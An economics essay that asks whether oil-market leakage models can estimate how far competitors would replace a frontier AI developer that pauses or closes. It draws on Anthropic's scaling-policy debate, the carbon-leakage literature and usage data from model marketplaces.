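# Why oil-market leakage models fit frontier AI poorly, and how else to measure replacement

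## The claim that another developer would fill the gap

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available at the time. People who think the technology is dangerous call on these companies to stop or slow down. A common reply is that competitors would carry on, so one company's stopping would change little. Oil producers make the same argument to campaigners, and economists test it by estimating the leakage rate, which is the share of one supplier's withheld output that other suppliers replace. Total output stays the same if the rate is 100% and falls by the full amount withheld if the rate is zero.

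### Anthropic's policy on pausing

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has put its version of the claim into its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It first published the policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the early versions tied each new level of capability to a set of safeguards, and that the company would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

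Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic's reason, given in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies would lose their ability to study safety. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

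Anthropic still commits to pausing under narrow conditions, which it sets out in an appendix. If it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. That promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. A model is "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

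The older pledge had exceptions from the start. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and that the second version widened this exception. If another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, "because the incremental risk from Anthropic would be small". The old policy therefore already used the replacement claim to justify an exception. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if others did not follow, but under the revised policy it starts lower and promises more only if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

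Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends the claim in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by one developer "as an opportunity rather than a warning". He declines to name them, so outsiders cannot check this. The view extends beyond Anthropic. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in.

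Critics reacted sharply, mostly over trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected their responses in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Oliver Habryka said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him the policy was binding. He thought the old text was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company held to account for the broken promise. Ruben Bloom had predicted years earlier that competition would erode such commitments. In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic called a move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". Mowshowitz worried that pointing at other companies would become "a basically universal excuse" for going ahead at almost any level of risk.

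Williams and Freund object that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the risks serious, and might have prompted others to act. If so, a calculation that holds competitors' plans fixed will overstate replacement. Karnofsky answers that there will probably be a long period in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince anyone that they are dangerous. He expects that a lone slowdown during that period would look like crying wolf. Neither side has a test case from a frontier developer, so both are forecasting how governments and competitors would respond.

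The policy does set terms for using the argument. Anthropic calls it "marginal risk analysis", meaning an argument that its systems add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic relies on it while the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish what it knows about how competitors' capabilities and safeguards compare with its own. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve the report. The policy does not require an estimate of how much competitors would do, or how soon, if Anthropic stopped, even though "unavoidably" implies that their systems would pose these risks anyway.

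The argument also applies only to a company acting alone, because if every developer slowed together, nobody would be left to fill the gap. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic, by its own logic, ought to push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since made some moves in that direction. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that it was planning a policy framework on the speed of AI research.

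### Three meanings of "replaced"

A developer who says that others would replace it could mean any of three things:

- People would use the same amount of AI. This is the meaning closest to an oil leakage rate.
- A given capability would arrive at the same date.
- The same kind of developer would be in the lead, with similar care over testing and safeguards.

Competitors can replace most of a developer's lost use without matching its timing or its testing, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer that handles 30 of every 100 requests to AI models closes down. Competitors pick up 28 of the 30, so they replace about 93% of the lost use. But the closed company would have reached some new capability in March, and the nearest competitor reaches it in August. That competitor then tests its model for two weeks before release, where the closed company would have taken two months. The claim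 that others would fill the gap is nearly true of use, but the capability arrives five months later, from a developer that tests less. The opposite can also happen. If two developers are level and one stops, the capability may arrive on time even though many customers of the one that stopped refuse to switch.

Anthropic's argument mixes these meanings. It expects others to carry capabilities forward without Anthropic, but with less care. In that case they would not replace Anthropic in the sense of who leads, and the claim changes from "stopping would change little" to "stopping would do harm", which needs more evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on the same premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that when many actors can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier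 Essay*, replies that a company can set a good example from second place, and says Amodei concedes this. If that is right, it weakens the case for staying in front but not the case for staying in the market.

In the same essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was pausing after all. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company has halted general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, which gives it six more weeks for safety work. Amodei called the delay a proactive step, not a response to a particular danger. The February policy did not forbid this, and in April Anthropic (2026) had added a clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

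This pause is a much smaller event than a closure. Customers can still use the models already on sale, so the amount of AI in use may hardly change. The pause delays a capability only if Anthropic would have reached it first. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors may have expected few customers to leave over a six-week delay, but share prices move for many reasons, so one day's trading is weak evidence.

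### Who would do the replacing

At the end of November 2026, the main frontier developers were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from all three between 9 and 18 November. Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Tencent, were close behind.

Anthropic has the best claim to the lead on general tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent composite of several tests, and had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Google had led narrowly and briefly. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) put Gemini 4 Carbon at 59, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57. OpenAI released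 GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and a scoreboard of 26 November by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had Anthropic and OpenAI tied on model quality.

A different model leads on Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers and models are rated on a chess-style scale. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the ranking for 16–22 November, put Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points, Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, 22nd with 1488. By the standard formula for such ratings, the 39-point gap between first and 22nd means that voters prefer the leader's answer about 56 times in 100. For everyday questions, a user who lost the top model would often be nearly as happy with the 22nd. But the votes measure preference, and are much weaker evidence of how models compare on long or difficult work.

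None of these rankings can show whether Anthropic holds the "significant lead" described in its policy, because they cover only released models. The policy depends on a future "highly capable" model and on what Anthropic believes about its competitors' plans, and an outsider would have to take much of that on trust.

### The economic terms

When a supplier stops selling, the price rises, so other suppliers sell more and some buyers buy less. How much of the lost supply other suppliers replace depends partly on *elasticity*, the percentage change in the quantity supplied or demanded when the price changes by one percent. If the elasticity of oil supply is 0.5, a 10% rise in price increases the quantity supplied by about 5%.

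A *homogeneous good* is one that buyers treat as interchangeable, whoever makes it. Crude oil of a given grade comes close. A *differentiated product* differs from its competitors in quality or fit, so buyers do not treat them as interchangeable. AI models fall between the two. Meta sells a model for repetitive tasks at $0.10 per million input tokens (the short chunks of text by which developers bill), while Anthropic charges $8 for Claude Fable 5.2. Customers who pay eighty times as much do not regard the two as the same good. Products at the top of the market look more alike. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same as Fable 5.2. But their fit still differs by task, since Gemini 4 Carbon trailed Anthropic's coding tool on programming while leading the general index.

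An input is *rival* if one firm's use of it leaves less for others. Chips and engineers' working hours are rival. When a developer closes, its chips and its engineers' time become available to the remaining companies, which speeds them up. Knowledge is *non-rival* because any number of firms can use a training method at once. If the closed company was a source of such methods, the remaining companies lose something they had been getting cheaply, which slows them down. An oil field that shuts also releases rigs and crews, but other producers seldom depended on it for ideas.

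A *network effect* exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a telephone does. Network effects are one cause of *winner-take-most* markets, in which a small lead brings a much larger share of the returns. In such a market, which company inherits the lead matters a great deal, even if total use barely changes.

### The comparison with fossil fuels

People have compared AI developers with fossil fuel producers before, but in informal argument. In one online forum exchange about divestment (pulling money out of an industry to weaken it), a participant argued that campaigns against fossil fuels could work because solar power and batteries offered an alternative, whereas AI had practically no substitute. Another replied that divestment reinforces itself, because less money and worse public feeling make alternatives cheaper and regulation easier to pass.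 Both were asking whether the world could do without the product, whereas a leakage rate addresses only whether other companies would supply it.

No published study appears to have estimated a leakage rate for an AI developer, so the oil calculation still needs to be tested on AI. It might work tolerably well for routine use, where models are similar and price matters, but poorly for estimating when a new capability will arrive.

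## How replacement is calculated for a barrel of oil

When a company shuts an oil well in New Mexico, a producer on another continent may pump more in response, but nobody can observe the link. Economists therefore estimate replacement indirectly, from how strongly suppliers and buyers respond to price. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) set out the calculation step by step in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*. They had in mind investors who want to buy oil and gas wells, retire them and sell carbon credits for the avoided emissions. Those credits are worth little if other wells replace most of the lost output.

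### The leakage formula

Write S(p) for the amount that all suppliers produce at price p, and D(p) for the amount that all buyers use. The two are equal when the market is in balance. Now one supplier withholds q barrels that it could have sold at a profit. At the old price buyers want more oil than suppliers produce, so the price rises until

S(p) − q = D(p).

Differentiating both sides with respect to q shows how far the price rises for each barrel withheld:

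S′ · dp/dq − 1 = D′ · dp/dq, and therefore dp/dq = 1 / (S′ − D′).

S′ and D′ are slopes, the change in barrels supplied or used when the price rises by a dollar. S′ is positive and D′ is negative, so the price must go up. The extra oil from other suppliers is the price rise multiplied by the slope of supply, which gives the leakage rate, L = S′ / (S′ − D′). Multiplying the top and bottom by the price and dividing by total output turns the slopes into elasticities:

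L = η / (η − ε),

where η is the elasticity of supply and ε is the elasticity of demand, a negative number because people buy less when the price rises. Higher output and lower use close the gap between them, and L is the part that higher output closes.

Suppose the world produces 100 million barrels a day, the supply elasticity η is 0.5, the demand elasticity ε is −0.5, and one producer withholds a million barrels, or 1% of the total. A price rise of 1% brings supply and demand back into balance. Other suppliers produce half a million barrels more and buyers use half a million fewer, so leakage is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 50%. If suppliers were twice as responsive, with an elasticity of 1, the price would rise by two-thirds of 1% and they would replace 67% of the withheld oil.

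Leakage is zero if other suppliers cannot produce more at any price (η = 0), or if buyers stop buying at the slightest price rise (ε approaches minus infinity). It is 100% if buyers use the same amount at any price (ε = 0), or if other suppliers can produce any amount at today's price (η approaches infinity). Prest and colleagues find neither condition for 100% leakage plausible for oil. Drivers can travel less or buy electric cars, and the oil price moves when demand changes, which it would not do if supply were unlimited at today's price. Supporters of drilling in the United States have still argued that leakage is 100%, which they call "perfect substitution".

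In this model, as with oil, competitors would replace all of an AI developer's output only if its users would pay any price or if competitors could serve them all without charging more. The second condition is less far-fetched for AI than for oil because copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but competitors would still need enough chips to run the copies.

The formula counts only suppliers who would respond to a small change in price. A field that already pumps at full capacity adds nothing to η, however large it is, and neither would a large AI company with no spare chips. The company must also be withholding oil that it would otherwise have sold. Closing a field that was about to shut anyway has no effect, and neither does pausing an AI model that its developer was not ready to release.

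### Estimates for real oil fields

Prest and colleagues took their elasticities from earlier research. For demand they kept 21 estimates, ranging from −0.12 to −0.53, with an average of −0.33. Many of these were for petrol, and they halved those because crude oil makes up about half of the pump price. For supply they found only nine usable estimates, ranging from 0.25 to 0.55, with an average of 0.42. The averages give

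L = 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.33) = 56%.

The paper uses long-run elasticities, which are usually larger than short-run ones because people need time to drill wells or replace cars. It also shows that the formula still holds over many years when companies can store oil, if the elasticities are averaged over the whole period.

To reflect the uncertainty, they ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run drew one supply elasticity and one demand elasticity from the published estimates, then picked a field to close and a field to replace it. The fields came from the Oil Climate Index plus Gas, a database of greenhouse gas emissions for 586 oil and gas fields that produce about two-thirds of the world's supply. They paired each of nine categories of withheld oil with each of 17 categories of replacement and did 10,000 runs per pair, for a total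 of 1.53 million. The average leakage rate was about 57%.

### Who replaces whom

One barrel of oil does more damage than another, because some fields leak more methane or take more energy to work. The second equation accounts for this:

dE/dq = −e + ēL.

Here dE/dq is the change in global emissions for each barrel withheld, e is the emissions intensity of that barrel (the greenhouse gases released in producing, refining and burning it), and ē is the average emissions intensity of the barrels that replace it. For each barrel withheld, closing the field avoids e in emissions, and the replacements add back Lē, where L is the fraction of the barrel that other producers supply. Buyers in this model treat barrels as interchangeable, but emissions intensity can differ between barrels, so the result depends on whose oil is withheld and whose replaces it.

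The table gives some of the average results of Prest and colleagues, in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per barrel.

| Oil withheld | Oil that replaces it | Emissions of the withheld barrel | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 520 | 220 |
| Light oil | Average | 500 | 200 |
| Canadian oil sands | Average | 650 | 350 |
| Canadian oil sands | Canadian oil sands | 650 | 280 |

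Withholding a barrel generally reduces emissions by about 40 to 50% of the barrel's gross emissions, but the ranges are wide. For oil sands replaced by average oil, the reduction fell between 170 and 520 kilograms in 95% of the runs.

Emissions fell in 98.68% of all runs. This is a strong result about the direction of the effect, but the runs varied only the inputs and assumed the formula was correct. Since L cannot exceed 100% in this formula, emissions can rise only if the replacement oil is dirtier than the oil withheld. For example, if oil sands at 650 kilograms replaced light oil at 500, the closure would raise emissions once leakage passed 500/650, or 77%. Prest and colleagues consider that pairing unlikely, since light oil would more plausibly replace light oil. They could not estimate which field would respond to the closure of another, so by default they let any field be the replacement,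 with larger fields more likely.

The same equation can be written as −e(1 − L) + (ē − e)L. The first part is the benefit of using less, and the second is the change in harm when a different supplier provides the rest. If leakage is 100%, only the second part remains. Anthropic's argument that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace has this form, since it depends on nearly full replacement by companies whose models do more harm.

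High leakage makes the result very sensitive to that difference. In the invented example where competitors picked up 28 of a closed developer's 30 requests, total harm would rise if they caused just over 7% more harm per request (30/28 is 1.07). At oil's leakage rate of 57%, the replacements would have to cause about 75% more harm. An AI developer that relies on this argument therefore needs good evidence about how much competitors would replace and how careful they are. The calculation also works only for harms that can be counted per request.

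### What the calculation takes for granted

Counting harm per request is one of several assumptions that fit oil well enough and fit AI less well.

- **One price.** Crude oil trades on a world market, so when one producer withholds oil, buyers and sellers everywhere face a higher price. AI models have no common price. Each developer sets its own, and may deal with a rush of new customers by limiting how much they can use. For companies that set prices, a supply curve is hard even to define.
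- **Interchangeable units.** A refinery can usually replace one field's oil with another's, though many refineries suit particular grades. For AI this is reasonable for routine requests and doubtful for long or difficult work.
- **Suppliers who can expand.** Oil producers respond to a higher price by drilling more. AI companies can serve more requests if they have the chips. A higher price cannot buy more of a capability that nobody has yet developed, although it may encourage a company to spend more on research.
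- **Harm that adds up by quantity.** A tonne of carbon dioxide causes much the same warming whoever emits it. Some harms from AI also add up, such as the emissions from running data centres, or spam. But if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, its first release with weak safeguards might matter more than millions of later requests.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, because people who call for a pause are mostly worried about harms of that kind. We could learn little about those harms even from a perfect estimate of how many requests would go to competitors.

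The derivation gives the effect of withholding one more barrel, and even a big oil field is a small part of the world market. A frontier developer, however, might serve a large fraction of all users, and elasticities measured for small price changes may not hold when it closes. Prest and colleagues suggest updating the oil elasticities at least every five years, because the estimates change slowly. AI products change much faster, and economists don't have decades of AI price studies to average.

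### Goods that are only partly interchangeable

Economists have already relaxed some of these assumptions, mostly in research on climate treaties. There, "carbon leakage" is the share of some countries' emissions cuts that is offset by higher emissions elsewhere. It can happen because factories in the countries that cut lose business to competitors abroad, or because those countries use less fuel, which makes fuel cheaper for everyone else.

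Researchers mostly estimate replacement with computable general equilibrium models, which simulate production, trade and prices across whole economies. Many of these models use an assumption named after the economist Paul Armington, that buyers see the same kind of good from two countries as different products, so that French and Chinese steel, for example, are imperfect substitutes. An "Armington elasticity" measures how readily buyers switch between them when their relative price changes. The higher it is, the more trade shifts in response to a given price change.

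Gerlagh and Kuik (2007), in *Carbon Leakage with International Technology Spillovers*, compared 18 leakage estimates from models of this kind. All but one were between 2% and 21%. The exception was 115%, from a model in which Mustafa Babiker assumed that energy-intensive goods from different countries were perfect substitutes. The same model gave 20% with imperfect substitutes. Leakage could pass 100% because production moved to countries that used energy less efficiently, so the replacement was again dirtier. Leaving that result out, Gerlagh and Kuik found that leakage tended to be higher when goods were closer substitutes. The sample was small, and the two factors they kept explained only 42% of the variation, but 100 controlled runs of a single model showed the same pattern.

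These results suggest that treating AI models as a commodity overstates how much of a developer's use competitors would replace, at least where customers have reasons to prefer its products. The size of the error depends on where those customers would go, which a single market-wide elasticity cannot show.

Gerlagh and Kuik also found that leakage was lower where the supply of fuel responded more to price. In the oil formula, more responsive supply means more leakage. The results differ because a treaty reduces demand for fuel, whereas closing an oil field reduces supply. If fuel producers respond to a fall in demand by producing less, less cheap fuel is left for other countries to burn. An AI developer that closes reduces both the supply of AI and the demand for chips, which leaves more chips for its competitors.

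### Technology that spreads

Climate policy, such as a carbon price, may also lead people to develop machines that use less energy. If other countries adopt those machines, even without a carbon price of their own, their emissions fall, which offsets some of the leakage.

Gerlagh and Kuik added this effect to a large trade model and simulated the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty. Without the effect, leakage was about 14% if the United States and Australia took part and 17% if they did not. Leakage turned negative, meaning that emissions also fell in the other countries, once technical change shared freely between countries accounted for 20 to 30% of the shift away from carbon. Gerlagh and Kuik called the finding tentative, and in their simpler model it depends heavily on fuel supply. The required share was 28% with a supply elasticity of 2, but with an elasticity of 0.1 it was over 500%,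 which is impossible.

*Carbon Leakage Revisited* (Di Maria and van der Werf, 2006) reaches a similar result with a model of two identical countries, one of which caps its emissions. Leakage is always positive if inventors cannot choose which industry their inventions will help. Letting them choose the more profitable industry lowers leakage in every case but one, where it stays the same, and makes it negative if the elasticity of demand for energy relative to labour is above 2. The paper leaves open whether an elasticity that high is realistic.

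In both models, the country that cuts its emissions keeps inventing, and its inventions help other countries pollute less. An AI developer that paused its releases and spent the time on safety research could have a similar effect if competitors adopted its methods, but a developer that closed would have no new methods to share.

### Negative leakage without new technology

*Negative Leakage* (Fullerton, Karney and Baylis, 2011) shows that leakage can be negative even if nobody invents anything. Its model economy has two industries that share a fixed stock of capital, and the government raises a carbon tax on one of them. The taxed product becomes more expensive, so consumers buy more of the other, and that industry's emissions rise. But the taxed industry also replaces carbon with capital, for instance by building wind turbines. This draws capital away from the other industry, which shrinks.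 *Negative Leakage* calls this second process the "abatement resource effect".

With the tax on the other industry held fixed, their result simplifies to

change in the other industry's emissions = α · θ · (σU − σY) · t,

where α is the taxed industry's share of the capital, θ is the share of carbon in its costs, and t is the percentage increase in the tax. σU measures how easily consumers switch between the two products, and σY how easily the taxed industry switches from carbon to capital. Leakage is negative whenever σY is larger than σU. Fullerton and colleagues illustrated this with a 10% tax increase. With σU at 0.5, the other industry's emissions rose by about 1% if the taxed industry could not replace carbon at all, and fell by about 4% if σY was 2.

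Later researchers tested whether negative leakage would still occur in more realistic models. The original model assumed that suppliers would provide any amount of fossil fuel at a fixed price. Winchester and Rausch (2013), in *A Numerical Investigation of the Potential for Negative Emissions Leakage*, found that net leakage was negative only when the elasticity of fuel supply was at or near infinity, while measured values are below 1. Carbone, in *Linking Numerical and Analytical Models of Carbon Leakage*, simulated a carbon tax that cut emissions from electricity by 20% and got leakage of about 9.5% in his central case. His few negative results, the lowest −8.5%, all assumed perfectly elastic fuel supply. When fuel becomes cheaper because the taxed industry buys less of it, the extra burning elsewhere outweighs the effect of the lost capital.

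Net negative leakage is therefore possible but unlikely for oil and carbon. The mechanism is still useful for thinking about AI, because what happens to a developer's resources depends on how it withdraws. A company that pauses new models and moves its chips and staff to safety work keeps them away from competitors, much as the taxed industry holds on to capital, whereas a company that closes makes them available.

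### Fixed stocks and discoveries

All these models treat replacement as a change in how much others produce. In the economist Harold Hotelling's 1931 model, only the timing can change, because owners of a limited resource choose when to extract it and, in most versions, eventually extract all of it. If one owner permanently closes a field, the price rises and the other owners pump sooner, but they have no more oil in the ground than before. Long-run leakage is therefore zero, even though leakage in the first few years may be high.

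Prest and colleagues reject Hotelling's account of oil. They say its empirical support is weak, and argue that cheap alternatives would leave some oil in the ground, with the amount depending on price. They note that even if Hotelling were right, faster pumping would still make some of the warming happen sooner.

Withdrawal can also delay a discovery, but the long-run result is the reverse of that for oil. If two companies are working towards the same training method and one stops, the other may find it five months later. Because knowledge is non-rival, the second company then has the whole method, so replacement is complete and the withdrawal has only delayed the discovery by five months. This assumes that the second company was going to succeed and that nothing, such as a new law, stops it in those months. If so, the long-run leakage rate is 100% whether the delay is five weeks or five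 years, so the length of the delay has to be measured separately.

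## Checking whether users would move to a rival's model

A developer's withdrawal delays new capabilities and also affects the people who already use its models. A leakage rate measures the total share of their use that would move to rivals. It doesn't distinguish between those rivals, even though their models differ in quality, price and testing.

For goods like these, economists who study mergers use the *diversion ratio*, the share of users leaving one product who go to a particular rival. Adding up a developer's diversion ratios to all its rivals gives its leakage rate. The remaining users take the *outside option*, which here means doing the work without a commercial AI model or not doing it at all.

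Diversion ratios also sharpen the harm calculation for oil, which multiplied the leakage rate by the average harm of the replacement barrels. Write D₁, D₂ and so on for the diversion ratios from the withdrawing developer to each rival, e for the harm its own requests cause, and e₁, e₂ for the harm the rivals' requests cause. The change in harm for each request it withholds is then

−e + D₁e₁ + D₂e₂ + …

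As with oil, this works only for harms that add up request by request.

### A rough estimate from market shares

The quickest way to get diversion ratios is the *logit* model of choice. Each user gives every option a score, made up of an average appeal that is the same for everybody and a random personal taste, and picks the highest. Under the standard assumption about those tastes, an option's market share is its own weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If developer j closes, its weight drops out of the sum, so every other share grows by the same factor, 1/(1 − s_j), where s_j is the share that j had. Rival k gains s_j · s_k/(1 − s_j). Dividing by the s_j users who left gives

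D = s_k / (1 − s_j).

Suppose a developer with 40% of the market closes. One rival has 30%, another has 20%, and the outside option has 10%. The larger rival gets 30/60, or 50%, of the closed developer's users, and the smaller one gets 20/60, or 33%. The other 17% stop using AI models for that work, so rivals replace 83% of the lost use.

Published market shares leave out the outside option, so someone has to guess its size, and the estimate of how much lost use rivals would replace depends heavily on that guess. If the outside option made up half the market and the three developers kept their relative sizes, rivals would replace only 36% of the lost use. A developer can therefore make itself look almost fully replaceable by assuming that nearly everyone would keep using AI.

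### When some products are closer substitutes than others

Under the logit rule, people who lose one option switch to the others in proportion to how popular those already are. In a textbook example, half of a town's commuters drive, a quarter take red buses, and a quarter take blue buses on the same route. If the blue buses stop running, nearly all their passengers will take the red ones, but under the rule two-thirds of them (50/75) would drive. Similarly, a company that loses its coding model will look for another good coding model, however popular a cheap translation model may be.

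A *nested logit* model deals with this by sorting the options into groups. A number between 0 and 1, written σ, measures how strongly users stay within a group. If σ is zero, the groups make no difference and the simple rule applies. When σ is close to 1, nearly everyone who loses a product picks another from the same group. If a developer closes, the weight of its group shrinks by the factor

(1 − g)^(1 − σ),

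where g is the developer's share of the group's use.

Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, estimated σ for language models. OpenRouter gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one interface and publishes usage data for each. Lisk took 27 weeks of this data, from August 2025 to February 2026, and divided the models into open and closed. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so any company with enough chips can run it. Customers can get a closed model only from its developer or the developer's partners.

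He put σ at 0.78. By his estimates, a 10% rise in one product's price increases use of other products in the same group by about 1.3% and use of products in the other group by less than 0.1%. Substitution was about 15 times stronger within a group than between the two groups, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 49.

Putting 0.78 into the earlier example changes the answer a lot. Suppose the closing developer and its larger rival make closed models, and the smaller rival makes open ones. The closing developer had 57% (40/70) of the closed group's weight. When it closes, the group's weight falls from 70 to about 58, all of which now belongs to the larger rival. The open rival and the outside option keep their weights of 20 and 10.

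| Where the users go | Share of the market before | Simple logit | With two groups, σ = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed rival | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| Open rival | 20% | 33% | 7% |
| Outside option | 10% | 17% | 3% |

Grouping raises total replacement from 83% to 97%. The trade models in the previous section gave the opposite result, with less leakage when goods were imperfect substitutes. Replacement rises here because the closest substitute is another developer's model. If the closest substitute were doing the work by hand, grouping would lower replacement.

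The harm also depends on which rival users move to. Suppose the open rival's models cause twice as much harm per request as the others, perhaps because users can strip out the safeguards. Shutting down the developer then raises the total harm from all requests by about 6% under the simple rule, but by only about 1% with groups.

Lisk's paper lists an adviser, so it is probably student work. He had to assume the size of the market and set it at twice the use on OpenRouter. If he sets it at three times, his estimate of σ rises above 1, which makes no sense in the model. His outside option also includes people who use AI through other channels, so his results cannot show how many users would give up AI altogether. The prices of individual models hardly changed during the period, so he merged each company's models into tiers to get enough variation. But a tier's average price moves whenever customers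 switch between models inside it. I trust the direction of his result, that open and closed models compete mostly among themselves, much more than the ratio of 15.

### What users did when new models came out

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) covers the same market on a larger scale, combining OpenRouter's figures for 2025 with records of the firms that bought models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service between July 2023 and June 2025. It found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score on a composite of standard tests. If buyers saw the two as interchangeable, most would have switched, but closed models supplied more than half of the tokens throughout 2025. The introduction puts the open models' share of tokens "consistently below 30%", though the detailed figures show it rising from about 25% in January to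 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the tests may miss real differences in quality, or that buyers worry about privacy and customer support.

Demirer and colleagues also estimated a price elasticity of −1.11 for open models that several companies host at once. It measures how much business a host loses when it charges more than other hosts of the same model. A host that raised its price by 1% lost about 1.1% of its tokens. The loss would be far larger for a true commodity, since customers could get the identical model elsewhere, but hosts differ in speed and reliability, and OpenRouter's software often picks the host for the customer. The figure should not be used in the oil formula as the elasticity of demand for AI, which Demirer and colleagues expect to be substantially smaller.

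Closed developers rarely change their prices. Weighted by use, their prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open models. In the oil calculation, other producers pump more because the price has risen. If prices don't change, a closed developer's customers go to their next choice, provided that rivals have enough chips to serve them.

Few firms regularly use a second model. In the Azure data, the share of firms using more than one model in a month grew from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still relied on a single model for over 90% of their use. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models in those years, so a firm's second model often came from the same company as its first.

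New model launches give the best clues about which models users treat as substitutes. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by almost as much as use of 3.7 Sonnet grew, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were barely affected. Most of Claude 4 Sonnet's users likewise came from 3.7 Sonnet, although many stayed with the older model. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which one popular coding app offered free, drew few users from other models and seem to have added new use.

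If withdrawing a model would reverse the effect of launching it, these launches suggest that users who lost the newest Claude model would mostly return to an older one, and that some use of the cheap models would disappear if the models did. But Demirer and colleagues compared use in the 20 days before and after each launch without a control group, so another event in the same weeks could have distorted the results. Launches are also a poor guide to what would happen if Claude's developer closed, because the older Claude models would go too, and nobody has observed what users would choose then. If an open developer closed, however, other companies could go on hosting the models it had already released.

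### The case for treating models as a commodity

The evidence for the opposite view has grown stronger since 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Other developers will soon sell models as good as today's for much less, so a user who can wait loses little when one supplier leaves.

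Most users do not need the best model. In December 2025, 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models scoring about 0.6 or below on the test composite, when the best model scored above 0.7. Programmers chose stronger models on average (0.51) than people doing translation (0.32). The investor Tunguz reported that by August 2026, about 84% of tokens among OpenRouter's leading models went to models below the state of the art. Six models handled 80% of the volume, with roughly 77% of the frontier's measured performance at one-fortieth of the price of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's flagship. The Russian-language report *Пользователи массово отказываются от лучших продуктов Anthropic в пользу дешевых аналогов*, from 24tv.ua, describes businesses that keep flagship models for the hardest tasks and send routine work to older Claude models or open Chinese ones.

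Switching is also technically easy. One of OpenRouter's founders pitched it to developers as a single paid interface with almost no switching costs between models (AI Engineer, 2025). OpenRouter handled more than 10 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, according to *The State of Model Routing* (AI Engineer, 2026). A firm that already sends its requests through such a service may be able to replace a lost model by changing one line of settings.

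Models have become more alike in overall strength. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, tracked ratings on the voting site Arena. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4. For every 10 points further a developer trailed the best rival in a category, such as maths or creative writing, its next release gained 4.8 more points in that category.

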